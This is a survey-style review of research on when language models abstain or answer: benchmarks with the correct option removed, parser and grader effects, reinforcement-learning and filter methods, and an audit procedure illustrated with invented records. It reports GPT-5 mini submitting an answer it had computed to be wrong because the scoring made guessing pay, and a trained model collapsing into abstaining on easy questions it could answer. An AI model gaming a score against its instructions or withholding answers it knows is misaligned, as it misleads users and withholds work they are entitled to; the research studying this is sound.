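The prompt set the score at 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One version gave only these scores. Another also told the model to abstain if unsure, and the main version told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table shows how often they picked a wrong option on questions they had reliably solved. They abstained on the rest of these questions.

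| Model | Original accuracy | Scores only | "If unsure" | "If none is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | – | – | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | – | – | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94.1% | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | – | – | 19.4% |
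| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Telling the models to abstain if unsure made little difference for most, perhaps because a model that has just computed the right value isn't unsure of it. Telling them that the list might not contain the answer helped all six models that received every version. Gemini 3.0 Flash's errors fell by more than two-thirds, so most of those errors probably came from assuming that one of the options had to be right.

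Changing the penalty to 0.5 or 2 points moved the error rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. This is a weak test of whether models respond to penalties, because with 4 points for a correct answer, answering pays when

p > λ/(4 + λ),

which is 11%, 20% and 33% for the three penalties. Suppose a model suspects that the question contains a misprint and sees a one-in-four chance that the nearest option is the intended answer. At a penalty of 1, picking that option has a higher expected score than abstaining, although the main instruction forbids it.

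GPT-5 mini seems to have reasoned this way in the two examples that Kim and Jung print. In one, it correctly computed the sum of a series as about 1.58198, which was not among the choices, and picked 1.618 as the closest. In the other, it worked out that the smallest graph with a certain property has 3 vertices and noted that 3 was not among the choices. It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6".

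Kim and Jung don't report how many of the wrong picks were like these. Some may have a different cause, because the models saw the options when they first solved the questions. A model that finds the answer by testing each option may be unable to derive it when it isn't listed. Asking the same questions with no options would separate the two cases. The study also never offered ABSTAIN while the correct option was present, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect score.

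On a smaller set of 340 four-option questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Qwen3-8B did so on 32.7%. Outside math, wrong options are often less clearly wrong, and a model may pick the least bad one.

### How the parser changes the result

Kim and Jung's main parser accepted small variations in how a model marked its answer, while a strict parser accepted only the exact format. Using the strict parser made no difference for four of the six models they compared, but it changed the results a great deal for the two GPT-4.1 models.

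| Model | Parser | Original accuracy | Wrong option picked, reliably solved questions | Wrong option picked, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | lenient | 95.3% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | strict | 70.9% | 23.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | lenient | 78.1% | 45.5% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | strict | 47.0% | 34.7% | 49.4% |

The strict parser discarded about a quarter of GPT-4.1 mini's correct answers because of their format. It also made both models look better at abstaining, although their replies were the same. Under this parser, a question counted as reliably solved only if the model had used the exact format all three times, which left a smaller and apparently easier set. The error rates over all questions changed much less.

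Unfinished replies distort the comparison between models too. Qwen3-8B has the lowest error rate in the first table, but that rate excludes unfinished replies, which rose from 5.6% to 21.4% of its replies after the correct option was removed. When every reply is counted, Qwen3-8B abstained on about 68% of the questions and GPT-5 on about 88%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kim and Jung kept out of the main results, was the worst case. Even the lenient parser could read only 0.1% of its replies to the original questions.

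### The same test on clinical questions

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose this option much less often than the models tested on math chose ABSTAIN. GPT-5 chose it on 19.2% of the questions, compared with 88.4% for ABSTAIN in math.

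The clinical study reports results for all 500 questions, including those the model originally got wrong, but its totals still give a minimum for the share of failures that weren't due to ignorance. GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 80.8% of the altered questions, compared with 17.2% when the correct option was there. Therefore, at least 63.6% of the questions went from right to wrong, or 77% of those it had answered correctly.

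| Model | Original accuracy | Abstained after removal | Originally correct, then wrong (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 73% |

Llama's published figures don't add up, so the last column uses the lower of its two possible error rates. Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, since each question had four options and each model answered it only once.

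Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognize missing information, but the questions were intact and only the list of options was faulty. For a model that knows the answer, "insufficient information" is false, so every available reply was wrong in some way. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of this option matters, because GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about twice as often as "I don't know". GPT-5's stated confidence also partly reflected the problem. It was above 80% for only about 23% of its wrong picks, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

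### The right conclusion and the wrong submission

The most direct evidence of wrong finalisation comes from comparing the conclusion in a model's reasoning with the answer it submits. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*. They gave five models 300 grade-school math problems, each with five options, the last being "Something else". In one version, none of the listed numbers was correct, so "Something else" was always the right answer. Trained students checked the reasoning by hand and accepted it only if every step was right, while a program graded the selected option.

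| Model | Reasoning correct | Selection correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.0% | 5.3% |

On at least 63% of the problems, GPT-3.5 reached the correct solution but then submitted the wrong option. When the correct number was on the list, it selected the right option 83.7% of the time, so it could normally match a result to an option. Song and colleagues describe models that reach the correct number, don't find it among the options, and recalculate repeatedly to arrive at one of the listed values.

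GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, shows no such loss. It selected the correct option more often than it reasoned correctly, because a miscalculated number also matches none of the listed answers and so leads to "Something else". On a set of logic questions, it selected correctly 83.7% of the time but reasoned correctly only 41.8% of the time. Correctly choosing an option like "Something else" is therefore weak evidence that the model knew why it was correct.

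All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and a single student graded most of each model's replies. GPT-5 mini's two printed examples show that the same failure survives in newer models, but nobody has measured its rate in them by hand. Automatic measurement is harder, since a program must first find the conclusion in the reasoning. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, the program that did this agreed with the official labels on 90.7% of replies when the experimenters tried it on final answers. A gap of a few points between reasoning and submission could be nothing more than extraction error. (Ling and colleagues' classifier, which they used to argue that "Unknown" overrides finished reasoning, had the same weakness to a greater degree.)

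A model can also abandon a correct answer while it is still reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solved a competition problem with a short token budget and failed with a longer one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned a correct answer. In one, it reached 220, wrote that it might have counted some cases twice, and changed the answer to 198. The sample contains only changes from right to wrong, so it can't show whether reconsidering does more harm than good.

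*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such losses are unusual once a solution is complete. It uses a program to track every intermediate result in Qwen3-8B's reasoning on logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks. When the model kept searching or checking after it had a complete correct solution, its odds of ending with a wrong answer were 0.08 times those in other reasoning of the same length on the same task. When it committed to an answer that contradicted the task or its own results, the odds were ten times as high, but this is nearly true by definition because such an answer is already wrong.

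A model can seem to lose the correct answer partway through writing it. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) counts cases in which a model gives the correct answer a probability of at least 20%, measured at the first token, and then outputs a wrong answer. In about 80% of them, the output's first token fits the correct answer but the rest doesn't, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". Because "Adam" begins both names, a model that never considered Adam Smith could produce the same numbers.

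### Knowing the parts but not the whole

In the cases above, the model had already reached the answer, but *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies models that know every fact an answer requires and fail to combine them. The models have to put historical events in order, or say which event happened after a given one or between two others.

A wrong answer to the combined question counted as a failure of composition only if the facts involved were stable and the model also answered each part of the question correctly when asked separately. A fact counted as stable only if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions about it. The table shows the failure rates for Qwen2.5-7B, first with the standard prompt, which allowed one to four sentences of reasoning, and then with a prompt that told the model to think step by step.

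| Facts needed | Failed, standard prompt | Failed, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% of 25 | 12.5% of 16 |
| 4 | 69.8% of 53 | 39.3% of 28 |
| 6 | 78.9% of 38 | 68.8% of 16 |
| 8 | 81.1% of 37 | 55.6% of 9 |

Occasional recall errors can't easily explain these rates. If the model recalled each of eight facts correctly 95% of the time, it would recall all eight on 66% of the questions and fail on the rest.

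Lack of room to reason explains much of the failure. Qwen3-8B ran with its thinking mode off in the main test. Turning it on corrected 23 of 32 failures. The model had only the parts of those answers at first, but it could assemble them when the format allowed it. (Aggarwal's small trained model also did worse under a format that left no room for reasoning.)

Yu and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B failed on 88.9% of combined questions when the prompt supplied all the facts, which would rule out poor recall as the cause. But their detailed figures contradict this result. They report 97% accuracy on one group of 33 questions, which means one error, yet they count 11 failures in that group.

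The scoring inflates the failure rates in other ways. The prompt told the models to reply INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE if they were genuinely uncertain, but Yu and colleagues scored that reply as wrong whenever the facts were real. In a review of 251 failures from two smaller sets of questions, 27 were abstentions and 70 were scoring or format problems.

Abstaining was often sensible on these questions. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 122 of them, all built from facts it knew, in three formats.

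| Prompt | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then a tagged answer | 26.2% | 3.3% | 70.5% |
| Tagged answer only | 19.7% | 25.4% | 54.9% |
| Plain text | 15.6% | 45.9% | 38.5% |

The plain prompt has the lowest accuracy. Compared with the first prompt, it produces 10.6 fewer correct answers per 100 questions but also 32 fewer errors, so it scores better if the penalty for an error is more than 0.33 times the credit for a correct answer. Knowing the facts wasn't enough for the model to answer these questions, so most of its abstentions were necessary.

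The grader, another language model, rejected many correct answers. In a check of 225 replies, it accepted only 57% of those that a person judged correct, and only 24% for Qwen2.5-7B. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the usual error rate is probably lower. Some answer keys are also doubtful. In one printed example of a failure, the question was what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The model correctly answered with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, but the key lists only the Cuban Missile Crisis.

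The models clearly do worse at combining facts than at recalling them, and extra reasoning reduces the gap. The size of the gap remains uncertain.

### Correct results lost by software

Sometimes the model's output is correct, but the program around it returns the wrong answer. In *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026), a language model only translates a math problem into a fixed notation, and ordinary software then computes the answer. One user asked for the probability of rolling more than 4 with a fair die. The model correctly translated the condition as "greater_than_4", but the software had no rule for conditions of that type. It kept its default count of 0 favorable outcomes and returned a probability of 0 instead of 1/3.

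Because 0 is a valid probability, no later step could flag the answer. From the output alone, the system would seem not to understand dice. The model's contribution was right, but it didn't have the full answer because the software was supposed to compute it. Bruno fixed this by listing the conditions the software recognizes and making it abstain on any other.

Graders can discard correct answers in much the same way. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, at first required exact matches. It marked "the entire limb" wrong because the answer key had "entire_limb". It counted a wrong answer as a reasoning failure if the model had been given the relevant rule. After the developers rewrote some questions to list the permitted answers, these failures fell from 168 to 77. Listing the options also makes a question easier, so some of the 91 failures that disappeared may have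 been real errors.

Software that abstains on unfamiliar input can still give a wrong answer when the input has a familiar form but the wrong content. Moxia gave no wrong answers on 5,000 competition problems, but Bruno had designed its rules around those problems. On a set of grade-school word problems, Moxia answered 1,100 and got 171 wrong. Bruno attributes such errors to the translation step, where the model can turn a story into plausible but incorrect equations, which the software then solves correctly.

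## Training the model to abstain, or filtering its answers

Developers can improve a model that abstains badly by training it to choose better when to answer, or by leaving it unchanged and adding a filter to select which of its answers to release. Wang and colleagues' external threshold was a simple filter, and Nguyen and colleagues' trained policy was a more elaborate one. Terven and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode off.

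All the training questions came from TriviaQA. The tests used 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The main tests set the threshold τ at 0.65 or 0.85 and used the scale that gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

### How the filter works

The simplest filter uses P(True), the model's check of its own answer. Qwen first writes a short answer, under instructions not to abstain. A second prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks for True or False. The program doesn't wait for a reply. It reads the scores that the network gives to the two words as possible next tokens and takes the difference:

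z = score for True − score for False.

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns this difference into a probability. With scores of 14 and 11, for example, z is 3 and the probability is 95%.

Probabilities read this way were much too high, so Terven and colleagues calibrated them. They took 500 more TriviaQA questions, marked Qwen's answers right or wrong, and fitted two numbers, α and β, so that σ(αz + β) matched the marks as closely as possible. If α were 0.5 and β were −1, the answer with a z of 3 would get a calibrated probability of σ(0.5), or 62%. The program would then replace that answer with "IDK" at either threshold.

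The learned selector uses the same True-or-False prompt with a trained copy of Qwen. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 training questions, and a program marked all 8,000 by exact match. Training then adjusted a small set of added parameters so that the difference between the copy's scores for True and False predicted the marks. Terven and colleagues calibrated the result on the same 500 questions as before. The model that writes the answers never changed, so every filter judged the same test answers.

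| System | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong among answers | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Filter, not calibrated | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Filter, calibrated | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
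| Best reinforcement-learning version | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

The second and third rows rank the answers identically, so their difference comes entirely from calibration. The selector also ranked the answers better than the original score did, with an AUROC of 0.852 on TriviaQA compared with 0.779.

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and made fewer errors. At a threshold of 0.65, coverage was almost the same (about 41% and 40%), but the share of wrong answers fell from 23.0% to 16.2%. Nearly all the gain in coverage came at 0.85, where the selector answered 20.9% of the questions and the calibrated filter released only two answers out of 2,000. The selector was right on 88.7% of the questions it answered at that threshold, not far above the 85% it needed, and its score was only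 0.008.

The selector also withheld many correct answers. The uncalibrated filter's results imply that at least 46% of Qwen's TriviaQA answers were correct, but at the 0.85 threshold the selector released correct answers to only about 19% of the questions. Some of the correct answers it withheld were probably lucky guesses, which a good selector should withhold, but a perfect selector would have scored at least 0.068.

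On NQ-Open, the selector scored worse than always abstaining because it was right on only 54% of the questions it answered at the lower threshold and 66% at the higher one. Its ranking was still fairly good (AUROC 0.787), so the problem is more likely its probabilities. Terven and colleagues had calibrated them on TriviaQA, where Qwen is right much more often, and did not refit them for NQ-Open. Exact-match grading somewhat understated the selector's accuracy, but a partial human audit did not show that it beat always abstaining.

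### Rewarding the right choice

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several replies to the same question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. Terven and colleagues used the test's scoring rule as the reward and sampled eight replies at a time. Training made a reply more likely if its reward was above the average for the other seven, and less likely if it was below.

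They trained four versions, each with three random seeds. The versions differed in whether training compared replies in groups of four or eight, whether each question appeared with one threshold or with all three training thresholds (0.60, 0.75 and 0.90), and whether the reward used the stated threshold or always 0.75.

Training made the model abstain much more often. Average coverage on TriviaQA fell from 79.4% to between 27.5% and 46.3%, and the score rose from −0.141 to between −0.027 and 0.009. But those scores are close to zero, the score for always abstaining, and even the best version scored below the calibrated filter, which required no training of Qwen. None of the three design choices produced a clear gain. For example, making the reward depend on the stated threshold raised the score by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds and lowered it by 0.019 with the third.

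Raising the threshold also had little effect on the trained models. The table shows how many of 200 TriviaQA questions each system answered at each threshold.

| System | τ = 0.60 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, threshold in the prompt | 78.0% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Reward used the stated threshold | 29.8% | 30.3% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| Reward always used 0.75 | 46.3% | 47.5% | 43.7% | 43.0% |
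| Learned selector | 45.7% | 33.5% | 10.3% | 1.3% |

The selector responds to the threshold because an ordinary program makes the comparison. The two trained versions learned to abstain more often, but their abstention rates stayed about the same whatever threshold the prompt gave. Tying the reward to that threshold made no visible difference.

### How the penalty cancels out

Terven and colleagues point to a difficulty in the reward itself. Suppose the model replies to a question four times without abstaining, and one answer is right and three are wrong. At a threshold of 0.60, the right answer earns 0.40 and each wrong one earns −0.60. At 0.90, they earn 0.10 and −0.90. Every reward falls by 0.30, and so does the group's average, so the differences between the rewards and the average, which drive the training, stay the same. The table compares this group with one in which the model abstains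 once.

| Reply | Reward, τ = 0.60 | Minus average of the other three | Reward, τ = 0.90 | Minus average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four answers** | | | | |
| Right | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Wrong (three replies) | −0.60 | −0.33 | −0.90 | −0.33 |
| **Three answers, one abstention** | | | | |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Wrong (two replies) | −0.60 | −0.53 | −0.90 | −0.63 |
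| Abstains | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.57 |

In the second group, the abstention keeps its reward of 0 while the answers lose value, so a higher threshold favors it more. Its advantage over the other replies is τ minus the share of them that are right, here one-third. That is positive exactly when the model's success rate is below the threshold, which is the rule the training is supposed to teach. But the model can learn it only from questions on which it sometimes abstains. (Using rewards of 1, −λ and 0 instead doesn't help. A larger penalty then widens the gap between right and wrong answers, but there is still no abstention to reinforce.)

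The cancellation may not be the main reason for the weak results. Qwen abstained on about a fifth of the test questions before any training, so some groups probably contained both kinds of reply. Terven and colleagues offer it as a reason to check how varied the sampled replies are, not as an established cause.

### Abstaining on everything

The model also learns nothing from a group in which every reply is an abstention, because all the rewards are 0. A model that has come to abstain every time can therefore have trouble stopping. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how a penalty can lead a model to this point.

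If the model answers with probability p, the training signal for the choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does. Developers usually add a term to the training objective that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but the same factor weakens that pull. Training on hard questions keeps pushing the model to abstain, and because the same network handles all questions, the model also becomes more likely to abstain on easy ones.

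Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering across 500 easy test questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of those questions right. This is unusually clear evidence that the model abstained unnecessarily, because they tested its knowledge repeatedly as it stopped answering. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

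The mixture was designed to produce this collapse, and the model had to choose with its first token whether to answer or abstain, so ordinary training may be less fragile. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that training with the same form of reward left a model either answering nearly every problem or abstaining on nearly every one, depending on the penalty. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 70% of its answers right on problems with numerical answers. After training with a penalty that set the threshold for answering at 0.75, it still answered 94% of the problems. With a penalty that set the threshold at 0.90, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had earlier solved in all eight attempts.

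### Training that reduced errors

Other studies report clear gains from reinforcement learning. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's errors on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model could consult retrieved documents both before and after training.

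The results without documents are better evidence of what the model itself knew. Averaged over the four question sets, TruthRL training cut errors from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. A version that Wei and colleagues trained with no credit for abstaining got 36.7% right and almost never abstained. Compared with that version, TruthRL gave about 6 fewer correct answers and about 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If that version's score reflects what the model could have answered, roughly one in eight of TruthRL's abstentions was unnecessary.

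Wei and colleagues conclude that a model trained with TruthRL abstains only when it lacks the knowledge. Part of their evidence is that it abstained on 84.5% of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. A model that always abstained would score 100% on that test, so TruthRL's small loss of correct answers is better support for their conclusion.

The grader mattered as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with a simple rule-based program instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. A grader that rejects valid answers rewards answering less than it should. Terven and colleagues also trained with a rule-based grader, which may have worsened their results.

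Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, train a model to recognize flawed questions, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. They first showed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct about 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on math problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable one, "I don't know" earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explained what was missing, and any answer earned 0. (Correct formatting earned a further point on both.)

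Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and 81% of those abstentions came with a correct explanation. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. Wrongful abstention rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%; without the penalty for it, the rate was 36.2%.

Measuring from the starting figure of 9.4% overstates the effect of training. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untrained model abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions. It could therefore already spot many of the flawed questions, and a single demonstration was enough to make it abstain on them. Training raised that rate by about nine more points and reduced wrongful abstention by about three.

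In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason to a draft answer, write a short judgment of whether the draft is reliable, and then answer or abstain. One reward depends on whether this judgment is correct. Abstaining earns a reward if none of 16 sampled replies to the same problem is correct, and a penalty otherwise. The reward for correct answers has the largest weight. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

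| Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.1% | 20.9% | 0% |
| Rewards for accuracy and format only | 84.6% | 15.2% | 0.2% |
| Full method | 85.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% |

Ordinary training for accuracy produced nearly all the extra correct answers. The judgment and abstention rewards then removed more than a third of the remaining errors at no visible cost. The paper's headline figure, a 58% to 72% reduction in a "hallucination proxy", measures something else: how often the model endorses a draft that is wrong. (One of the supplementary results is doubtful, because the starting figures for a DeepSeek model are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B on all four tests.)

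Huang and colleagues also tracked 3,220 drafts by the trained Qwen model through to the final answer. Of 2,454 correct drafts, 33 led to no answer and 22 to a wrong answer. Of 747 wrong drafts, the model corrected 82, withheld 210 and submitted wrong answers for 455. After this training, the model seldom lost a correct answer, and its main remaining fault was submitting wrong answers when its drafts were already wrong.

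### Why the numbers don't line up

These studies reward abstention under different conditions, so they train for different behavior.

| Study | Main models | Training questions | When the reward favors abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terven and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | trivia | chance of being right below the threshold (0.60 to 0.90) |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B | factual questions | chance of being right below 0.50 |
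| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | math, 30% unanswerable | question probably has no answer |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | grade-school math | no correct reply among 16 |

As *TIAR* (2026) notes, TruthRL's rewards fix the confidence threshold for answering at 0.50. Under Terven and colleagues' scoring, TruthRL's version of Llama 3.1 8B, answering CRAG questions with retrieved documents, would gain about 0.07 per question at a threshold of 0.65 but lose about 0.08 at 0.85. REIN trains the model to answer even when only one attempt in 16 succeeds, which would be reckless at either threshold. Abstain-R1 does little to teach the model to abstain when it doubts its own ability, because on an answerable problem the model loses a point for admitting ignorance but gets no penalty for a wrong answer.

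Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared TruthRL with several filters more fairly, by setting each filter to answer the same share of questions as TruthRL. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 26.9% of TruthRL's answers were wrong. The average was 31.3% for a filter that measured how well several sampled answers from the model without TruthRL training agreed in meaning.

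They then separate how much of this advantage comes from better choices about when to abstain and how much comes from changes in the answers themselves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. A trained model might also decline 30 questions, 24 of which the original model got wrong, but correct five of the 16 remaining errors and introduce one new one. It would then make 12 errors in 70 answers, or 17%, without being any better at choosing when to abstain.

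That is close to what Zhang and colleagues found. The original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and on 84.6% of those whose answers the filter withheld. TruthRL did better than this filter because its answers were better. When they trained the models only for accuracy and filtered the answers with a probe, the error rate was 26.0%, slightly below TruthRL's. Across three versions of TruthRL, this approach led by an average of 1.5 points, but the lead came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two.

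### What a selector can reveal about knowledge

If a filter works, usable evidence about an answer was available and the original model did not act on it. The simple calibrated filter got nearly all of that evidence from the model. It used Qwen's own preference for True or False as its score, plus only two numbers that Terven and colleagues fitted. The filter beat always abstaining on TriviaQA, while Qwen did far worse when it decided for itself whether to answer.

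The learned selector's further gain is harder to interpret, because its training included 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. Terven and colleagues used the same marks to refit the original True-or-False score, which hardly changed coverage, errors or score. The selector must therefore have used something in the questions and answers that the original score missed. This may include knowledge inside Qwen that the plain True-or-False prompt didn't bring out. It may also include patterns in the marks, such as a kind of question that Qwen usually gets wrong or a style of answer that the exact-match grader tends to accept. A person who had never used Qwen could learn such patterns from the same examples.

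Training a much weaker model on the same examples would help to separate the two. If it selected Qwen's answers equally well, little of the gain would come from Qwen's knowledge. Without that control, the best clue is that the selector improved the AUROC by 0.14 on NQ-Open, which it had not trained on, compared with 0.07 on TriviaQA. This suggests it had learned more than the peculiarities of one trivia collection, but a general sense of which factual questions are hard would also carry over to NQ-Open.

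## How error audits classify the failures

An error audit examines failures one at a time and assigns each to a type or cause. Scores such as coverage and selective risk don't separate failures by cause. An answer can be marked wrong because the model lacked a fact, because it abandoned a correct result, or because the grader rejected valid wording.

For each question, an auditor needs to know the penalty for a wrong answer and have six pieces of evidence. The reference answer, or a note that none exists, establishes what the model should have replied. Forced answers, preferably many, test whether the model can produce the reference answer. A confidence score can provide a usable warning of error. The reasoning may contain the right answer, or a remark that the question is flawed, even when the reply does not. Comparing the raw output with the parsed output shows whether the scoring program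 read the reply correctly.

### A procedure for sorting failures

Suppose that the penalty is 3, so the threshold for answering is 75%, and that the auditor has 20 forced answers to each question. The auditor can ask these questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the case.

1. Would a careful reader accept the raw output? If so, the failure is a grading error.
2. Did the model abstain? If so, the abstention was unnecessary if more than 75% of the forced answers are right. Otherwise the cause is ignorance, and abstaining was the right choice.
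3. Does the submitted answer mean something other than what the model settled on in its reasoning? If so, it is a well-formed but wrong output.
4. Did the model have the right answer, either as a result in its reasoning or in more than 75% of its forced answers? If so, it is a wrong finalisation.
5. Did the model have a usable warning, either confidence below 75% or a remark in its reasoning that the question has no answer? If so, it is a confident hallucination. If not, the cause is ignorance, because the model lacked both the answer and any sign that it lacked it.

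Question 3 uses "well-formed but wrong" in a narrow sense, because the broad sense would cover almost every wrong answer that the parser accepts. A response that never finishes needs a separate label. Liu and colleagues identified unfinished responses mechanically, as outputs that lacked both the marker that ends the reasoning and a final answer in the required format.

Here are six invented records.

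| | Question (reference answer) | Reasoning | Raw output | Parsed as | Forced answers right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? (carbon dioxide) | Carbon dioxide | CO2 | CO2, no match | 20 of 20 | 98% |
| B | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? (George Eliot) | George Eliot, but not certain | I don't know | abstention | 19 of 20 | 82% |
| C | When did Congress adopt the Declaration of Independence? Reply as day/month. (04/07) | 4 July | 07/04 | 7 April | 3 of 20 | 96% |
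| D | How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 4? (10) | Counts all ten, then drops one as a repeat | 9 | 9 | 9 of 20 | 60% |
| E | A tank holds 90 liters. How long does a pump take to fill it? (none) | Notes that the flow rate is missing, assumes 10 liters a minute | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | none possible | 85% |
| F | What is the capital of Australia? (Canberra) | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | 0 of 20 | 93% |

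Record A is a grading error, because CO2 is carbon dioxide. Record B is an unnecessary abstention. When forced to answer, the model was right 19 times out of 20, and a model with a true success rate of 75% would do at least that well only about 2% of the time.

Record C is a well-formed but wrong output, because the model settled on 4 July but gave a reply that means 7 April in the required format. Most of the forced answers were wrong too, because they used the same format. Record D is a wrong finalisation, because the model counted correctly and then changed its answer. Record E is a confident hallucination, because the model noted the missing flow rate in its reasoning. Record F is a case of ignorance, because the model never gave the right answer, and its confidence did not indicate the error.

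### How a record changes type

Small changes to the procedure move every one of these records.

| Change | Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare text exactly, with no human reader | A | grading error | well-formed but wrong output |
| Raise the penalty from 3 to 30 | B | unnecessary abstention | ignorance |
| Raise the penalty from 3 to 30 | F | ignorance | confident hallucination |
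| Accept dates in either order | C | well-formed but wrong output | grading error |
| Ask question 4 before question 3 | C | well-formed but wrong output | wrong finalisation |
| Ask question 5 before question 4 | D | wrong finalisation | confident hallucination |
| Test knowledge by forced answers alone | D | wrong finalisation | confident hallucination |
| Look for warnings in the confidence score alone | E | confident hallucination | ignorance |

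Each of these changes is defensible, so two careful audits of the same replies can report quite different totals.

The number of forced answers also matters. REIN's training treats a question as within the model's ability if any of 16 sampled answers is right. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt passes that test 56% of the time. Huang and colleagues calculate that a model that gets all 16 wrong could still have a success rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence.

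They also compared the trained model's abstentions on grade-school math with 64 samples per question. For about 17% of the questions it declined, at least one sample was correct. Those abstentions were unnecessary by the loosest test, but if the model answers a question correctly only once in 64 attempts, it should decline at almost any penalty for wrong answers.

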